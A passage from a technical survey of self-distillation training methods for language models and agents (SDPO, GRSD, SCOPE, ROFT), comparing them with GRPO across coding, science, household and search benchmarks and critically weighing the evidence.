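It doesn't stop the teacher from changing between updates, because the student and the teacher are the same model. An update that damages the student also damages the next teacher, which then gives worse guidance. Hübotter and colleagues compared several ways of stabilizing the teacher on programming problems. One sets the teacher's weights to a moving average of the student's, which moves 1% of the way toward the student's current weights at each update. Another blends the current teacher's probabilities with those of the initial teacher. The table shows accuracy in percent over the first 90 training steps.

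| Teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 36.1 | 29.8 |
| Initial weights, frozen | 48.8 | 44.4 |
| Moving average | 49.3 | 45.3 |
| Blend with the initial teacher | 50.6 | 45.6 |

Training eventually diverged when the current weights served as the teacher. The frozen teacher did nearly as well as the two teachers that improved during training, so most of the benefit comes from stability.

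The student also outperformed the frozen teacher that trained it. When the initial model answered the problems with feedback in its prompt, it solved only 42.5% of them. A student can surpass its teacher because the teacher gets new feedback on every attempt, and the student accumulates the resulting corrections, though each may be small.

### Programming problems

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems from February to May 2025. Qwen3-8B, with its long "thinking" mode turned off, solved 27.9% of them before training. After 80 steps it solved 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Most of its advantage came from the medium and hard problems.

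However, the model was tested on the same 131 problems it had trained on, and training used a random half of the tests that determined the final score. Hübotter and colleagues point out that their model beat the published scores of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but this comparison isn't very informative because those models hadn't trained on these problems.

The result is reproducible. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, repeated the comparison with the same design and got 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. To test whether the improvement carries over to new problems, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, trained on half of the problems and kept the other half for testing. They ran each method four times. The middle columns of the table show percent accuracy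 on the training problems after 80 steps, measured with tests held back from training. The last two columns show the change on new problems, in percentage points, after 200 steps.

| Model | Practised, GRPO | Practised, SDPO | New, GRPO | New, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 44.1 | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 43.0 | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 36.2 | 48.5 | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO again leads on practised problems, but none of that lead transfers to new ones. Each half has about 65 problems, so GRPO's gains on new problems amount to only two or three problems. The two Qwen models lost even fewer with SDPO, but Olmo's drop is too large to dismiss. With both Qwen models, GRPO overtook SDPO on the practised problems after about 160 steps, so stopping at 80 had favoured SDPO.

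Both methods mostly learned things specific to the practised problems. With GRPO, Qwen3-8B gained about 20 points on those problems, compared with 3.7 on new ones. Sixty-five problems are very few for 200 steps of training, and a larger set might have helped SDPO generalise. But so far, the evidence from this benchmark is against SDPO making a model better at programming in general.

### Searching for the answer to one problem

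Overfitting does no harm when there is only one problem to solve. Hübotter and colleagues also ran SDPO on single hard problems, updating the model after every 16 attempts until one of its programs passed. Reward-only training can't help here because it has nothing to learn from until the first success, which ends the search.

The experiment used 19 problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solved, including nine for which it had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. One alternative was to keep sampling from the unchanged model. The other was a single long conversation in which the prompt included feedback on the model's earlier attempts, with the oldest feedback removed when the prompt was full. The table shows the percentage chance of finding a solution within 2,750 attempts.

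| Method | All 19 problems | Nine hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 72.3 | 41.5 |
| Long conversation | 68.4 | 35.6 |
| SDPO | 78 | 53.2 |

On one problem, SDPO found a solution after 321 attempts, while neither alternative found any. Its average advantage was smaller, with SDPO needing 894 attempts and independent sampling 1,145 when unsuccessful searches are counted as 2,750 attempts. Independent sampling was faster on eight of the 19 problems. The researchers left out problems that no method solved.

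The self-teacher could hardly solve these problems either. With one round of feedback in its prompt, the initial model failed to solve 15 of the 19. Identifying a wrong line can therefore help even when the self-teacher cannot produce a correct program. Removing one mistake leads to a different program and a different error message, which the next update can use.

### Science questions and tool use

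Other experiments used multiple-choice questions in four sciences and a tool-use task in which the model picks a software function and fills in its settings. These tasks gave no error messages, so the self-teacher received a successful attempt from the same group instead. With one configuration per method for all tasks, SDPO averaged 70.2% on held-out questions across two models, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

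Hübotter and colleagues also tuned both methods separately for each model and task. The table shows each method's highest accuracy, in percent, within five hours of training.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 74.5 | 80.6 | 63.3 | 71.4 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
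| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Tool use | 68.1 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |

SDPO did much better than GRPO in chemistry and physics, but worse in biology with both models and in tool use with Olmo. SDPO's clearest advantage is speed. In chemistry with Olmo, it took 50 minutes to reach the accuracy that GRPO reached in five hours.

Reporting only the highest score makes a method look better than it ends up if its accuracy rises and then falls. Adhinarta and colleagues instead compared Qwen3-8B's scores after 200 steps, when SDPO averaged 66.1% and GRPO averaged 67.0%. SDPO still led in chemistry, with 77.7% to GRPO's 68.9%. In tool use, SDPO finished at 53.5%, below the untrained model's 57.9%, while GRPO reached 66.3%. Training on one science with SDPO also lowered average accuracy on the other four tasks by 7 to 17 points, whereas GRPO raised it slightly.

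SDPO also shortened answers. Qwen3-8B's averaged 256 tokens with SDPO, about a third of the 821 with GRPO. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including the word "Wait" 25 times and a remark that it was going in circles, and then chose the wrong option. The SDPO model chose the right one after 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues interpret the shorter answers as a sign of more efficient reasoning, which may well be true for questions with four options. But checking and reconsidering are useful on harder problems. *STEPS* (2026) reports that SDPO also shortened answers to long mathematics problems, but accuracy declined.

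### Richer feedback and finer credit

SDPO differs from GRPO both in the information it uses and in how precisely it assigns credit. To separate the two effects, Hübotter and colleagues tested a version of SDPO that averages the advantages over an attempt and gives every token that average. This version assigns credit as coarsely as GRPO but still scored higher on LiveCodeBench, so part of SDPO's gain comes from the feedback itself. Assigning credit to one token at each position improved the score further, and the full method, which assigns credit to all of the likely alternatives, scored highest. In the earlier example, the one-token version would only discourage `set`, while the full method would also encourage `dict`.

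Another experiment varied what the self-teacher reads. The table shows, in percent, how often the teacher solved the programming problems itself before training and how well the student did after up to 60 training steps.

| Text in the self-teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Environment output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Successful attempt from the group | 42.4 | 42.6 |
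| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus a copy of the student's attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Error messages alone brought the student to about the level that GRPO reached in 80 steps. SDPO also needed a successful attempt to gain its large advantage. Adding error messages to the successful attempt barely changed the teacher's accuracy but raised the student's by almost six points. This is probably because many hard problems have no successful attempt to show, leaving error messages as the only guidance. A teacher's success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a student can learn from it.

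The last row shows a risk for any method that shows a model its mistakes. The self-teacher always reads the student's attempt while scoring it, but in this version its prompt also included a full copy beforehand. When the teacher wrote its own program, the output matched that of the failed attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% without the copy. The student's answers also became less varied. This result suggests that ERL is right to leave the failed attempt out of its retry prompt and keep only the reflection.

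### Imitating better answers or scoring the original ones

ERL and R3L have the model produce a better attempt and then train on it. Hübotter and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They had the initial model answer each problem with feedback in its prompt, then used supervised fine-tuning to train the student to produce the successful answers without the feedback. For the same number of training steps, this method requires twice as many generated answers as SDPO. The last column of the table averages scores on four tests unrelated to the training, which cover instruction following, general knowledge, difficult user requests and creative writing.

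| Training | LiveCodeBench v6 | Unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Imitating the self-teacher's successes | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

Imitation did slightly better than GRPO but six points worse than SDPO, and it lost the most on the unrelated tests. One likely reason is that imitation can use only the problems the teacher solves, while SDPO also learns from failed attempts. Imitation also trains the student on text it wouldn't have written itself, which can cause compounding errors.

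This is the closest available comparison between SDPO and retry-and-imitate methods, but it doesn't test ERL. The imitated answers came from a teacher that never improved, whereas ERL's retries come from the current model. ERL also uses rewards to train its attempts, reflections and retries. The coding scores again come from problems the model had practised on, where SDPO's advantage is largest.

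The differences in forgetting are small, with one point separating imitation from SDPO. They may also be specific to training on a single task. *Denser neq Better*, which trained models on a series of tasks, reports that SDPO forgot much more than GRPO.

### Model size

SDPO depends on the model understanding its feedback, which small models do less well. In tests with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO on the smallest models but much better on the largest. With the older Qwen2.5 models, it did better than GRPO at 7 billion parameters and worse at 1.5 billion. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge its own attempts in hindsight emerges with scale, and they expect larger gains with stronger models.

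Evidence from larger models doesn't yet support that expectation. Adhinarta and colleagues found that after 80 steps, SDPO led on practised problems by 2.9 points with Qwen3-8B and by 1.2 points with Qwen3-14B. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to a model with 120 billion parameters that wrote programs for graphics chips. The model succeeded on 26.3% of tasks when the self-teacher saw the results of running the code and on 30.4% when it didn't. The average varied by about eight points between runs, but the version without feedback was ahead in all three. These tasks had detailed numerical rewards, so the feedback may have added too little useful information for even a large model to benefit.

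### Why the signal is biased

Hübotter and colleagues describe SDPO's advantages as biased with respect to expected reward. A reward-only update is noisy because it depends on which attempts happened to succeed, but averaged over many attempts it moves the model towards a higher success rate. SDPO's average update instead moves the model towards the self-teacher's predictions, so if the teacher consistently misreads an error message, more attempts will reinforce the mistake. But SDPO's updates are also much less noisy, which would explain why it learns quickly at first.

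The bias can do harm even when the teacher is better than the student. Agrawal and colleagues prove this with an example in which a model chooses between an excellent, a mediocre and a bad answer. The last column adds the result of one small update (step size 0.1).

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% |
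| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% |
| Expected reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 |

The student differs most from the teacher on the mediocre answer, whose advantage is $\log(0.05/0.45) \approx -2.2$, so the update takes probability mainly from that answer. Most of that probability goes to the bad answer, which the student already gives half the time, so the expected reward falls. If the teacher stayed the same and the student trained until it matched the teacher, the expected reward would eventually rise to 0.325. But SDPO's teacher changes with every attempt and every piece of feedback, so the student may never reach that reward.

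SDPO also ignores how an early token affects what comes later. It compares student and teacher at each position but treats the attempt as fixed, so an early token is not penalized for the later disagreements it leads to. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which this leaves the reward at 1/3, while the full gradient raises it to 2/5. The example is contrived, since the branch where student and teacher disagree also happens to earn nothing. In Agrawal and colleagues' own method, which imitates the teacher more directly, passing later disagreements back to earlier tokens improved results on materials science. Hübotter and colleagues tried a similar correction in SDPO and found no measurable gain.

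Self-distillation also has a bias that reduces variety. Reward maximisation with a penalty for drifting from the original model preserves the relative frequency of equally correct answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the ideal model under self-distillation instead favours whichever answer the sample solutions make more likely. Because the model generates these solutions itself, they tend to resemble its common answers, which then become even more common. This fits the finding by Adhinarta and colleagues that SDPO produced fewer distinct programs per practised problem than GRPO.

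The same researchers measured the bias directly on the programming problems. They compared each method's update on the practised half with the GRPO update on the other half, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored +0.12 and SDPO −0.17, so a small SDPO step should lower the success rate on new problems. For Qwen3-14B, SDPO's score was indistinguishable from zero. SDPO's updates were also almost identical from run to run, while GRPO's varied widely. These measurements cover only the start of training, but they are consistent with the description of SDPO as a precise signal that can point in the wrong direction.

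### Combining the two signals

If SDPO's signal is steady but biased and GRPO's is noisy but unbiased, a combination might do better than either. Hübotter and colleagues tried a weighted sum:

$$A = \lambda A^{\text{GRPO}} + (1 - \lambda) A^{\text{SDPO}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the mix was much better than SDPO alone for the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters and gives less reliable hindsight. It was slightly worse for the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers conclude that the GRPO signal can harm a strong model, but they made this comparison after 80 steps on problems the models had practised, the conditions that favour SDPO most.

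Later methods choose between the signals case by case. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) trains on correct attempts with GRPO and on failed ones with SDPO, provided that the self-teacher has information to condition on. *I-SDPO* (2026) relies on the self-teacher early in training, when successes are rare, and uses it less as the model improves. It reserves groups that contain both successes and failures for reward learning, because the failures in those groups are useful evidence of what to avoid. I-SDPO averaged 70.3% on the four sciences, compared with 65.7% for SDPO, 56.7% for GRPO and about 66% for sample routing.

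## Distilling written lessons in multi-step agents

SDPO scores a single answer, and its feedback is about that answer. A household agent may take dozens of turns before it learns whether it succeeded, and any lesson it then writes will apply to only a few of those turns. For the agent that left the sink without washing the mug, the lesson "wash the mug before taking it to the desk" is right at step 6. At step 1, before the agent has found a mug, the same lesson might make a self-teacher favour walking to the sink, and distillation would then teach the agent to go there empty-handed.

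*SCOPE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a lesson about a whole attempt changes token probabilities at steps where it doesn't apply. It compared the probabilities for 33,602 steps with and without the lesson in the prompt. The lesson was irrelevant to 58% of the steps, and those steps contained 57.9% of the tokens whose probability changed. The changes were about as large as those at relevant steps. When a token's log-probability fell, it fell by an average of 0.38 at irrelevant steps and 0.40 at relevant ones. Some of these changes may be harmless differences in wording, but their size doesn't show whether the lesson is relevant to a step.

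The outcome of an attempt is also a poor guide to whether its individual steps were correct. Liu and colleagues used GLM-5.3, a large language model, to check every step of 1,400 WebShop attempts. It found mistakes in 29.8% of the steps in successful attempts and no mistake in 42.4% of the steps in failed ones.

### Group-Reflective Self-Distillation

One response is to combine lessons from several attempts and limit how much they can change the update. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do both. Their method, GRSD, came out of the Chinese company Baidu in July 2026 and works like this:

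1. **Attempts.** The model makes eight attempts at a task, and a program scores them. Each attempt gets its usual GRPO advantage, $A$.
2. **Reflections.** The model rereads each attempt, now knowing the outcome, and writes three points about what to repeat or avoid.
3. **Grades.** A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, grades each reflection from 0 to 3. It checks whether the reflection names the decisive steps, matches the record and gives usable advice. GRPO then trains the model to write reflections that get better grades.
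4. **Guide.** A frozen copy of the model reads all the reflections, sorted into successes and failures, and writes one short guide with a list of things to do and a list of mistakes to avoid.
5. **Scoring.** The frozen copy computes the probability of every turn twice, with and without the guide in its prompt.
6. **Update.** The change in probability makes the turn's advantage slightly larger or smaller.

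Steps 4 and 5 require at least one success and one failure in the group. If every attempt fails, the model can still learn to write better reflections, but it learns nothing about the task.

Zheng and colleagues show the reflections from one ALFWorld group, where the task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. Three attempts succeeded and five failed. Several of the reflections are poor. In one successful attempt, the agent first heated the mug in the microwave, and the reflection describes this as preparation for cooling. In a failed attempt, the agent cooled a bowl instead, and the reflection wrongly claims that this completed the task. The grader still gave that reflection 2 out of 3. The guide leaves out both errors. It recommends finding the mug, cooling it in the fridge and taking it straight to the coffee machine, and it warns against cooling the bowl.

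Merging reflections helps because chance events differ between attempts while the important steps recur. If the errors in the reflections were independent and equally large, comparing three successes with five failures would have about a quarter of the error variance of comparing one with one ($\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{5}$ against $1 + 1$). In practice the same model writes all the reflections, so it may repeat a misunderstanding in every one, which merging can't remove.

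### How the guide changes the update

For a turn with $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, let $h$ be the interaction so far and $z$ the guide. The effect of the guide is the average change in log-probability:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid z, h, y_{<k})}{\pi(y_k \mid h, y_{<k})}$$

GRSD turns this into a score $\hat{q}$, which is positive if the guide agrees with the outcome. That means it makes a turn from a successful attempt more likely, or a turn from a failed attempt less likely. The algorithm divides the score by the average size of such changes in the group and clips it to between −0.2 and +0.2. The new advantage is

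$$\hat{A} = A\,(1 + \lambda \hat{q})$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$, so the guide can change an advantage by at most 10%. Most turns with any noticeable effect will hit that limit, because a change only a fifth as large as the group's average is enough. With three successes in eight attempts, GRPO's advantages are +1.29 for a success and −0.77 for a failure. The mug task might then produce these values (the effects of the guide are invented):

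| Turn | Attempt | Effect of the guide | GRPO | GRSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool the mug in the fridge | succeeded | more likely | +1.29 | +1.42 |
| Heat the mug in the microwave | succeeded | less likely | +1.29 | +1.16 |
| Search the countertop | failed | more likely | −0.77 | −0.70 |
| Cool the bowl | failed | less likely | −0.77 | −0.85 |

The update still encourages the pointless heating and discourages the sensible search, only a little less than before. This limitation comes from the same rule that makes GRSD safer than SDPO, which is that the reward always sets the direction of the update. A bad guide can therefore distort only the size of the step, whereas in SDPO a mistaken self-teacher can push the model in the wrong direction. GRSD also can't introduce an action that the agent didn't take, because it only reweights what the agent wrote.

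The guide contains facts that the agent couldn't have known at the time, such as which countertop holds the mug, so an agent that happened to look there first gets extra credit for luck. Zheng and colleagues accept that their score measures agreement with hindsight and is not an unbiased estimate of what each turn contributed.

The complete loss adds the training of the reflections, with a small weight:

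$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{reflection}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01$$

A weight of 0.1 made the agent worse at its tasks, apparently because learning to reflect competed with learning to act. A weight of 0 slowed later progress.

### Results and ablations of GRSD

Zheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models, with 1.7, 3 and 7 billion parameters. GRPO and GRSD used the same number of attempts and updates. On average, GRSD outscored GRPO by 5.5 percentage points on ALFWorld, 7.2 on WebShop and 2.7 on a set of search questions. On ALFWorld tasks set in rooms that the agent hadn't trained in, GRSD reached 83.6%, 8.2 points more than GRPO. GRSD's extra work lengthened each update by 17%, from 284 to 333 seconds. The deployed agent needs neither the guide nor the reflections.

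The ablations used the smallest model. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Version | ALFWorld | Search questions | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRSD | 92.2 | 43.8 | 66.4 |
| Separate reflections, no merged guide | 89.8 | 42.7 | 65.6 |
| Guide from successes only | 88.3 | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Reference solution instead of a guide | 85.2 | 42.4 | 59.4 |
| Adjustment per token | 89.1 | 43.4 | 64.1 |
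| Adjustment per attempt | 85.9 | 42.9 | 61.0 |
| GRPO | 84.4 | 43.7 | 64.4 |

On ALFWorld, the guide and the turn-by-turn adjustment both seem to matter, since either replacing the guide with a reference solution or adjusting whole attempts instead of turns removes most of the gain. Leaving out reflections on failed attempts lowers the score by 3.9 points. But on the search questions, every weakened version did worse than GRPO, and the full method beat it by only 0.1. This model gained 2 points on WebShop, where the test has 128 tasks and the standard error is about 4 points. The clear WebShop gains came from the two larger models.

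A gain of almost 8 points on ALFWorld is surprisingly large for a 10% adjustment. The adjustment may have had this effect because it is consistent. Luck affects GRPO's advantages in both directions and tends to cancel out over hundreds of updates, while a small preference for useful turns accumulates. Practice at writing reflections may also have helped, as it did for Bensal and colleagues' models. The results have no error bars, so some of the gain could be variation between runs.

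Zheng and colleagues also replaced the model's own reflections with those of an external model, and the agent did worse. They conclude that a model learns best from guidance at its own level. However, they compared this agent with their complete method, which includes training the reflections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the guidance.

### SCOPE: correcting selected steps

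GRSD gives its self-teacher the guide at every turn, even when the guide is irrelevant. SCOPE, which Liu and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Ant Group published in October 2026, has the model first choose the steps for each lesson, then applies the lesson only at those steps.

The agent's model first needs supervised fine-tuning to learn to find and correct errors. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, provides the training examples by marking the errors in a small set of attempts and writing a short correction for each. After this fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model located errors better than a 7-billion-parameter model without it.

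During reinforcement learning with SCOPE, the model analyses its own attempts, whether or not they succeeded. For a failed attempt, it is also given the actions from any successful attempts at the same task. It returns up to five lessons, each with the steps to which the lesson applies, or none if it identifies no clear error. In the mug example, the lesson about washing would go into the self-teacher's prompt only at step 6. Tying lessons to specific steps resembles R3L's choice of a pivot, but SCOPE doesn't rewind the environment or retry the task.

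For each token of a selected step, the difference $\Delta$ between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities becomes an advantage:

$$A^{\text{dist}} = c \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha \Delta}{c}\right)$$

With Liu and colleagues' settings, $\alpha = 2.5$ and $c = 1$, a difference of 0.1 gives an advantage of 0.24, and the advantage can never exceed 1. This limit matters because the algorithm computes the teacher's scores once and then updates the student several times. In one run without the limit, the student's average log-probability fell to −2,716 while the teacher's stayed at −0.44. That gap fed into the next update, and training collapsed.

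SCOPE adds this signal to GRPO's loss, whereas GRSD multiplies GRPO's advantages by a factor. SCOPE can therefore learn from a group in which every attempt failed, if the model can find the errors without a successful attempt for comparison. In principle, it can also discourage a mistake in a successful attempt. But the distillation loss has a weight of only 0.01. If a tenth of the tokens belong to selected steps, a correction at full strength counts about as much as a GRPO advantage of 0.1, so the outcome will usually outweigh the correction in groups with both successes and failures.

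SCOPE also adds a reward bonus for successful attempts that are shorter than other successes at the same task. If three attempts succeed in 8, 12 and 20 steps, their bonuses are about 5, 2.5 and 0. The bonus doesn't use reflection, but it penalises many of the same mistakes, since mistakes usually make an attempt longer. It also provides a training signal when all attempts succeed and GRPO would otherwise have none.

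Liu and colleagues removed these components from the 3-billion-parameter model's training on ALFWorld. The scores are from step 180, except GRPO's, which is from its final checkpoint.

| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SCOPE | 98.4 |
| Without step lessons | 96.1 |
| One lesson per attempt, applied at every step | 96.1 |
| Lessons from a fixed collection | 95.3 |
| Without the length bonus | 93.0 |
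| Without the warm-up | 92.2 |
| GRPO | 76.6 |

Step selection, the paper's central idea, contributes the least. Applying lessons only at selected steps gained 2.3 points over applying one lesson everywhere, a difference of three episodes out of 128. The version without step lessons kept about nine tenths of SCOPE's advantage over GRPO. The measurements show that irrelevant shifts are a real problem, but solving it made little difference on this benchmark. ALFWorld may be too easy by this point to show a benefit, since only two episodes still fail. Testing GRPO with the length bonus but no reflection would show how much of the improvement comes from the reward alone.

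*DART-SD* (2026) maps attempts at tool-calling tasks onto a shared set of interaction states and uses this map, rather than the model's own judgement, to find the step where a failed attempt went wrong. It then distils hindsight at that step.

### Hints in a commercial coding agent

For Composer 2.5, Cursor also corrected the model at single turns. As in SDPO, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for alternative tokens, so a hint about available tools can teach it which tool to call instead. GRSD and SCOPE adjust only the tokens the agent wrote.

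Cursor used the method for coding style, communication and tool calls, which seem to be good uses for it. A confusing explanation or a style violation hardly affects whether the code passes its tests, so the final reward contains almost no information about it. A person, however, can easily describe the problem in a sentence. A call to a missing tool is also easier to find than the decision that caused a household task to fail twenty steps later.

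Cursor's announcement shows that the company considered the method worth using on a model with about a trillion parameters, but not how much the method helped. Cursor published no comparison with and without the hints, and Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor.

### Search agents

Hindsight can be especially misleading for an agent that searches for information. Suppose the question is which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. A teacher that has been given a successful attempt can answer without searching, so it lowers the probability of the query the student needs. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the three models answered about 30% of the search questions correctly before training, but only 0.3% to 1.4% after self-distillation without written lessons. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved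 Search Agents?* (2026) addresses the same problem.

*Search-E1* (2026) deals with this by hiding part of the successful attempt from the teacher. The teacher sees which queries the model sent and in what order, but not the passages they returned or the final answer, so it can recommend a good next query but can't skip straight to the answer. *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (2026) instead estimates how likely the student is to produce the necessary fact without another search, and adapts the teacher's feedback accordingly. With models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, this method had a higher average score across seven question sets than the other methods tested.

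A search also has a result that the algorithm can check. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) corrects a teacher's feedback according to how much each search's results helped. This measure agreed with the correctness of the final answer 82.2% of the time for the first search of an attempt and 70.0% of the time for later searches. Although the correction relies on a signal from the environment, it can backfire early in training, when most of the student's searches are bad. Applied at full strength from the start, it discouraged searching in general, and attempts shrank from 6.06 to 5.29 turns over the first 40 steps. Phasing it in gradually kept them at 5.78.

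### Comparing the gains over GRPO

GRSD and SCOPE have three models and two environments in common, so their results seem easy to compare. The table shows each paper's success rates (%) alongside its own GRPO baseline.

| Model and environment | GRPO (Zheng) | GRSD | GRPO (Liu) | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 92.2 | 46.1 | 92.2 |
| 3 billion, ALFWorld | 82.0 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 97.7 |
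| 7 billion, ALFWorld | 88.3 | 92.2 | 81.2 | 98.4 |
| 1.7 billion, WebShop | 64.4 | 66.4 | 38.3 | 78.9 |
| 3 billion, WebShop | 65.6 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 85.2 |
| 7 billion, WebShop | 74.2 | 82.8 | 72.6 | 84.4 |

In the first row, SCOPE and GRSD both finish at 92.2%, but SCOPE's gain over GRPO is 46.1 points and GRSD's is 7.8, only because their baselines differ. Training length probably explains much of that difference, since Zheng and colleagues trained this model for 600 updates on ALFWorld, while Liu and colleagues report SCOPE's scores at step 150. Zheng and colleagues used 240 updates in all other cases.

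The fairest of these comparisons is between GRSD and GRPO in Zheng and colleagues' paper. Both methods had eight attempts per task, the same number of updates and the same hardware. GRSD took 17% longer and used an external grader, but GRPO's performance had begun to level off on ALFWorld, so training it 17% longer would probably not have closed the gap there.

SCOPE's gains over GRPO are less informative about reflection, because SCOPE also used a different reward and a warm-up with annotations from a stronger model. Liu and colleagues report that SCOPE passed GRPO's final ALFWorld score after 25 updates, compared with 145 for GRPO, but this count excludes the warm-up. The same reservations apply to their largest experiment, in which a 32-billion-parameter model reached 99.2% on ALFWorld with SCOPE and 85.2% with GRPO after 150 steps. SCOPE's attempts averaged 7.7 turns, compared with 22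 for GRPO, though much of that reduction may come from the length bonus.

The comparison between SCOPE and GRSD is the weakest. Liu and colleagues report the same GRSD scores as Zheng and colleagues, even for each type of household task, so the scores almost certainly come from the earlier training runs. With the smallest model, the two methods tie on ALFWorld, but SCOPE had 150 updates after a warm-up and GRSD had 600 without one. SCOPE may well learn faster, but to show whether choosing the steps is better than merging the lessons, both methods would have to be run from the same starting model, with the same reward and number of updates.

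## Training only on the explanation: Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning

GRSD and SCOPE use written lessons to adjust how they train an agent's actions. Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT), which Light and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in September 2026, trains on the lessons alone. A coding agent attempts a task, explains how the attempt went, and learns to predict the words of that explanation. Its next attempt starts from the normal prompt, without notes, so any improvement comes from learning to explain its work.

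### How ROFT works

Each update has three steps:

1. **Attempts.** The model makes 64 attempts at software tasks, with up to 100 turns each to read files, edit code and run commands.
2. **Explanations.** The same model reads a shortened record of each attempt, the code change it submitted and the test results. It then writes four separate explanations. The prompt asks for a short paragraph that names an important assumption or decision, gives the evidence for or against it, corrects it if necessary, and describes when the lesson applies.
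3. **Training.** The model trains on up to 256 explanations, including the thinking it wrote before each one.

The loss is ordinary next-token prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{(h, y)} \sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid h, y_{<j})$$

Here $y$ is an explanation, $h$ is the prompt that contains the record of the attempt, and $T$ is the total number of explanation tokens. The model reads the actions in $h$ but isn't trained to reproduce them. Successful and failed attempts count equally, and nothing checks whether an explanation is right.

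In one failed attempt, the agent was repairing a Python library that creates database records for tests. The library crashed on any record with a field called "session", because one of its own functions had a parameter with that name. The agent renamed the parameter in the function that saves records, but not in a related function that first looks for an existing record, and one of 23 tests failed. The model explained that it had wrongly assumed one renaming would be enough, cited the failing test, and concluded that both functions needed the change. It advised looking out for such clashes when working with this library, particularly for common names like "user" or "id". The diagnosis is correct, but the advice is narrower than it could be, because checking related functions for the same bug would be useful in any library.

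### Results against GRPO

Light and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 tasks that it had solved at least once and failed at least once in three tries. This choice favours GRPO, which learns only from groups with differing scores. They also strengthened the GRPO baseline by penalising successful attempts that ran long and replacing groups whose scores were all the same.

The tests were SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, and SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 harder ones. The table shows the percentage of issues solved.

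| Training | Updates | Hours | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 44.2 | 23.9 |
| ROFT | 10 | 1.29 | 49.0 | – |
| ROFT | 20 | – | 49.2 | 29.0 or 26.8 |
| GRPO | 40 | 8.30 | 48.0 | 25.3 |
| GRPO | 90 | – | 46.0 | – |

The paper's main text reports a score of 29.0% for ROFT on Pro (212 solved tasks), but its abstract reports 26.8%. The abstract describes a run "without using a verifier", so the lower score may come from a version of ROFT in which the model was never told whether its attempt had passed, though the paper doesn't say this.

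ROFT's lead on Verified is six tasks out of 500, or 1.2 points. If each task is treated as an independent coin toss, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 3 points, so this lead is little evidence of a real difference. On Pro, the standard error is about 2.3 points and the gap is 3.7 or 1.5, depending on which score is right. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B, ROFT solved 58.8% of Verified and GRPO 55.8%, a gap of about one standard error. Both were trained for 20 updates, which for GRPO was half as many as with the smaller model. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

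ROFT did about as well as GRPO in much less time. With the larger model, it took 1.93 hours, compared with 5.33 for GRPO. With the smaller one, it passed the score GRPO reached on Verified after 40 updates in less than a sixth of the time. ROFT is faster partly because a GRPO update needs 256 attempts from groups with differing scores, while a ROFT update needs 64 attempts of any kind.

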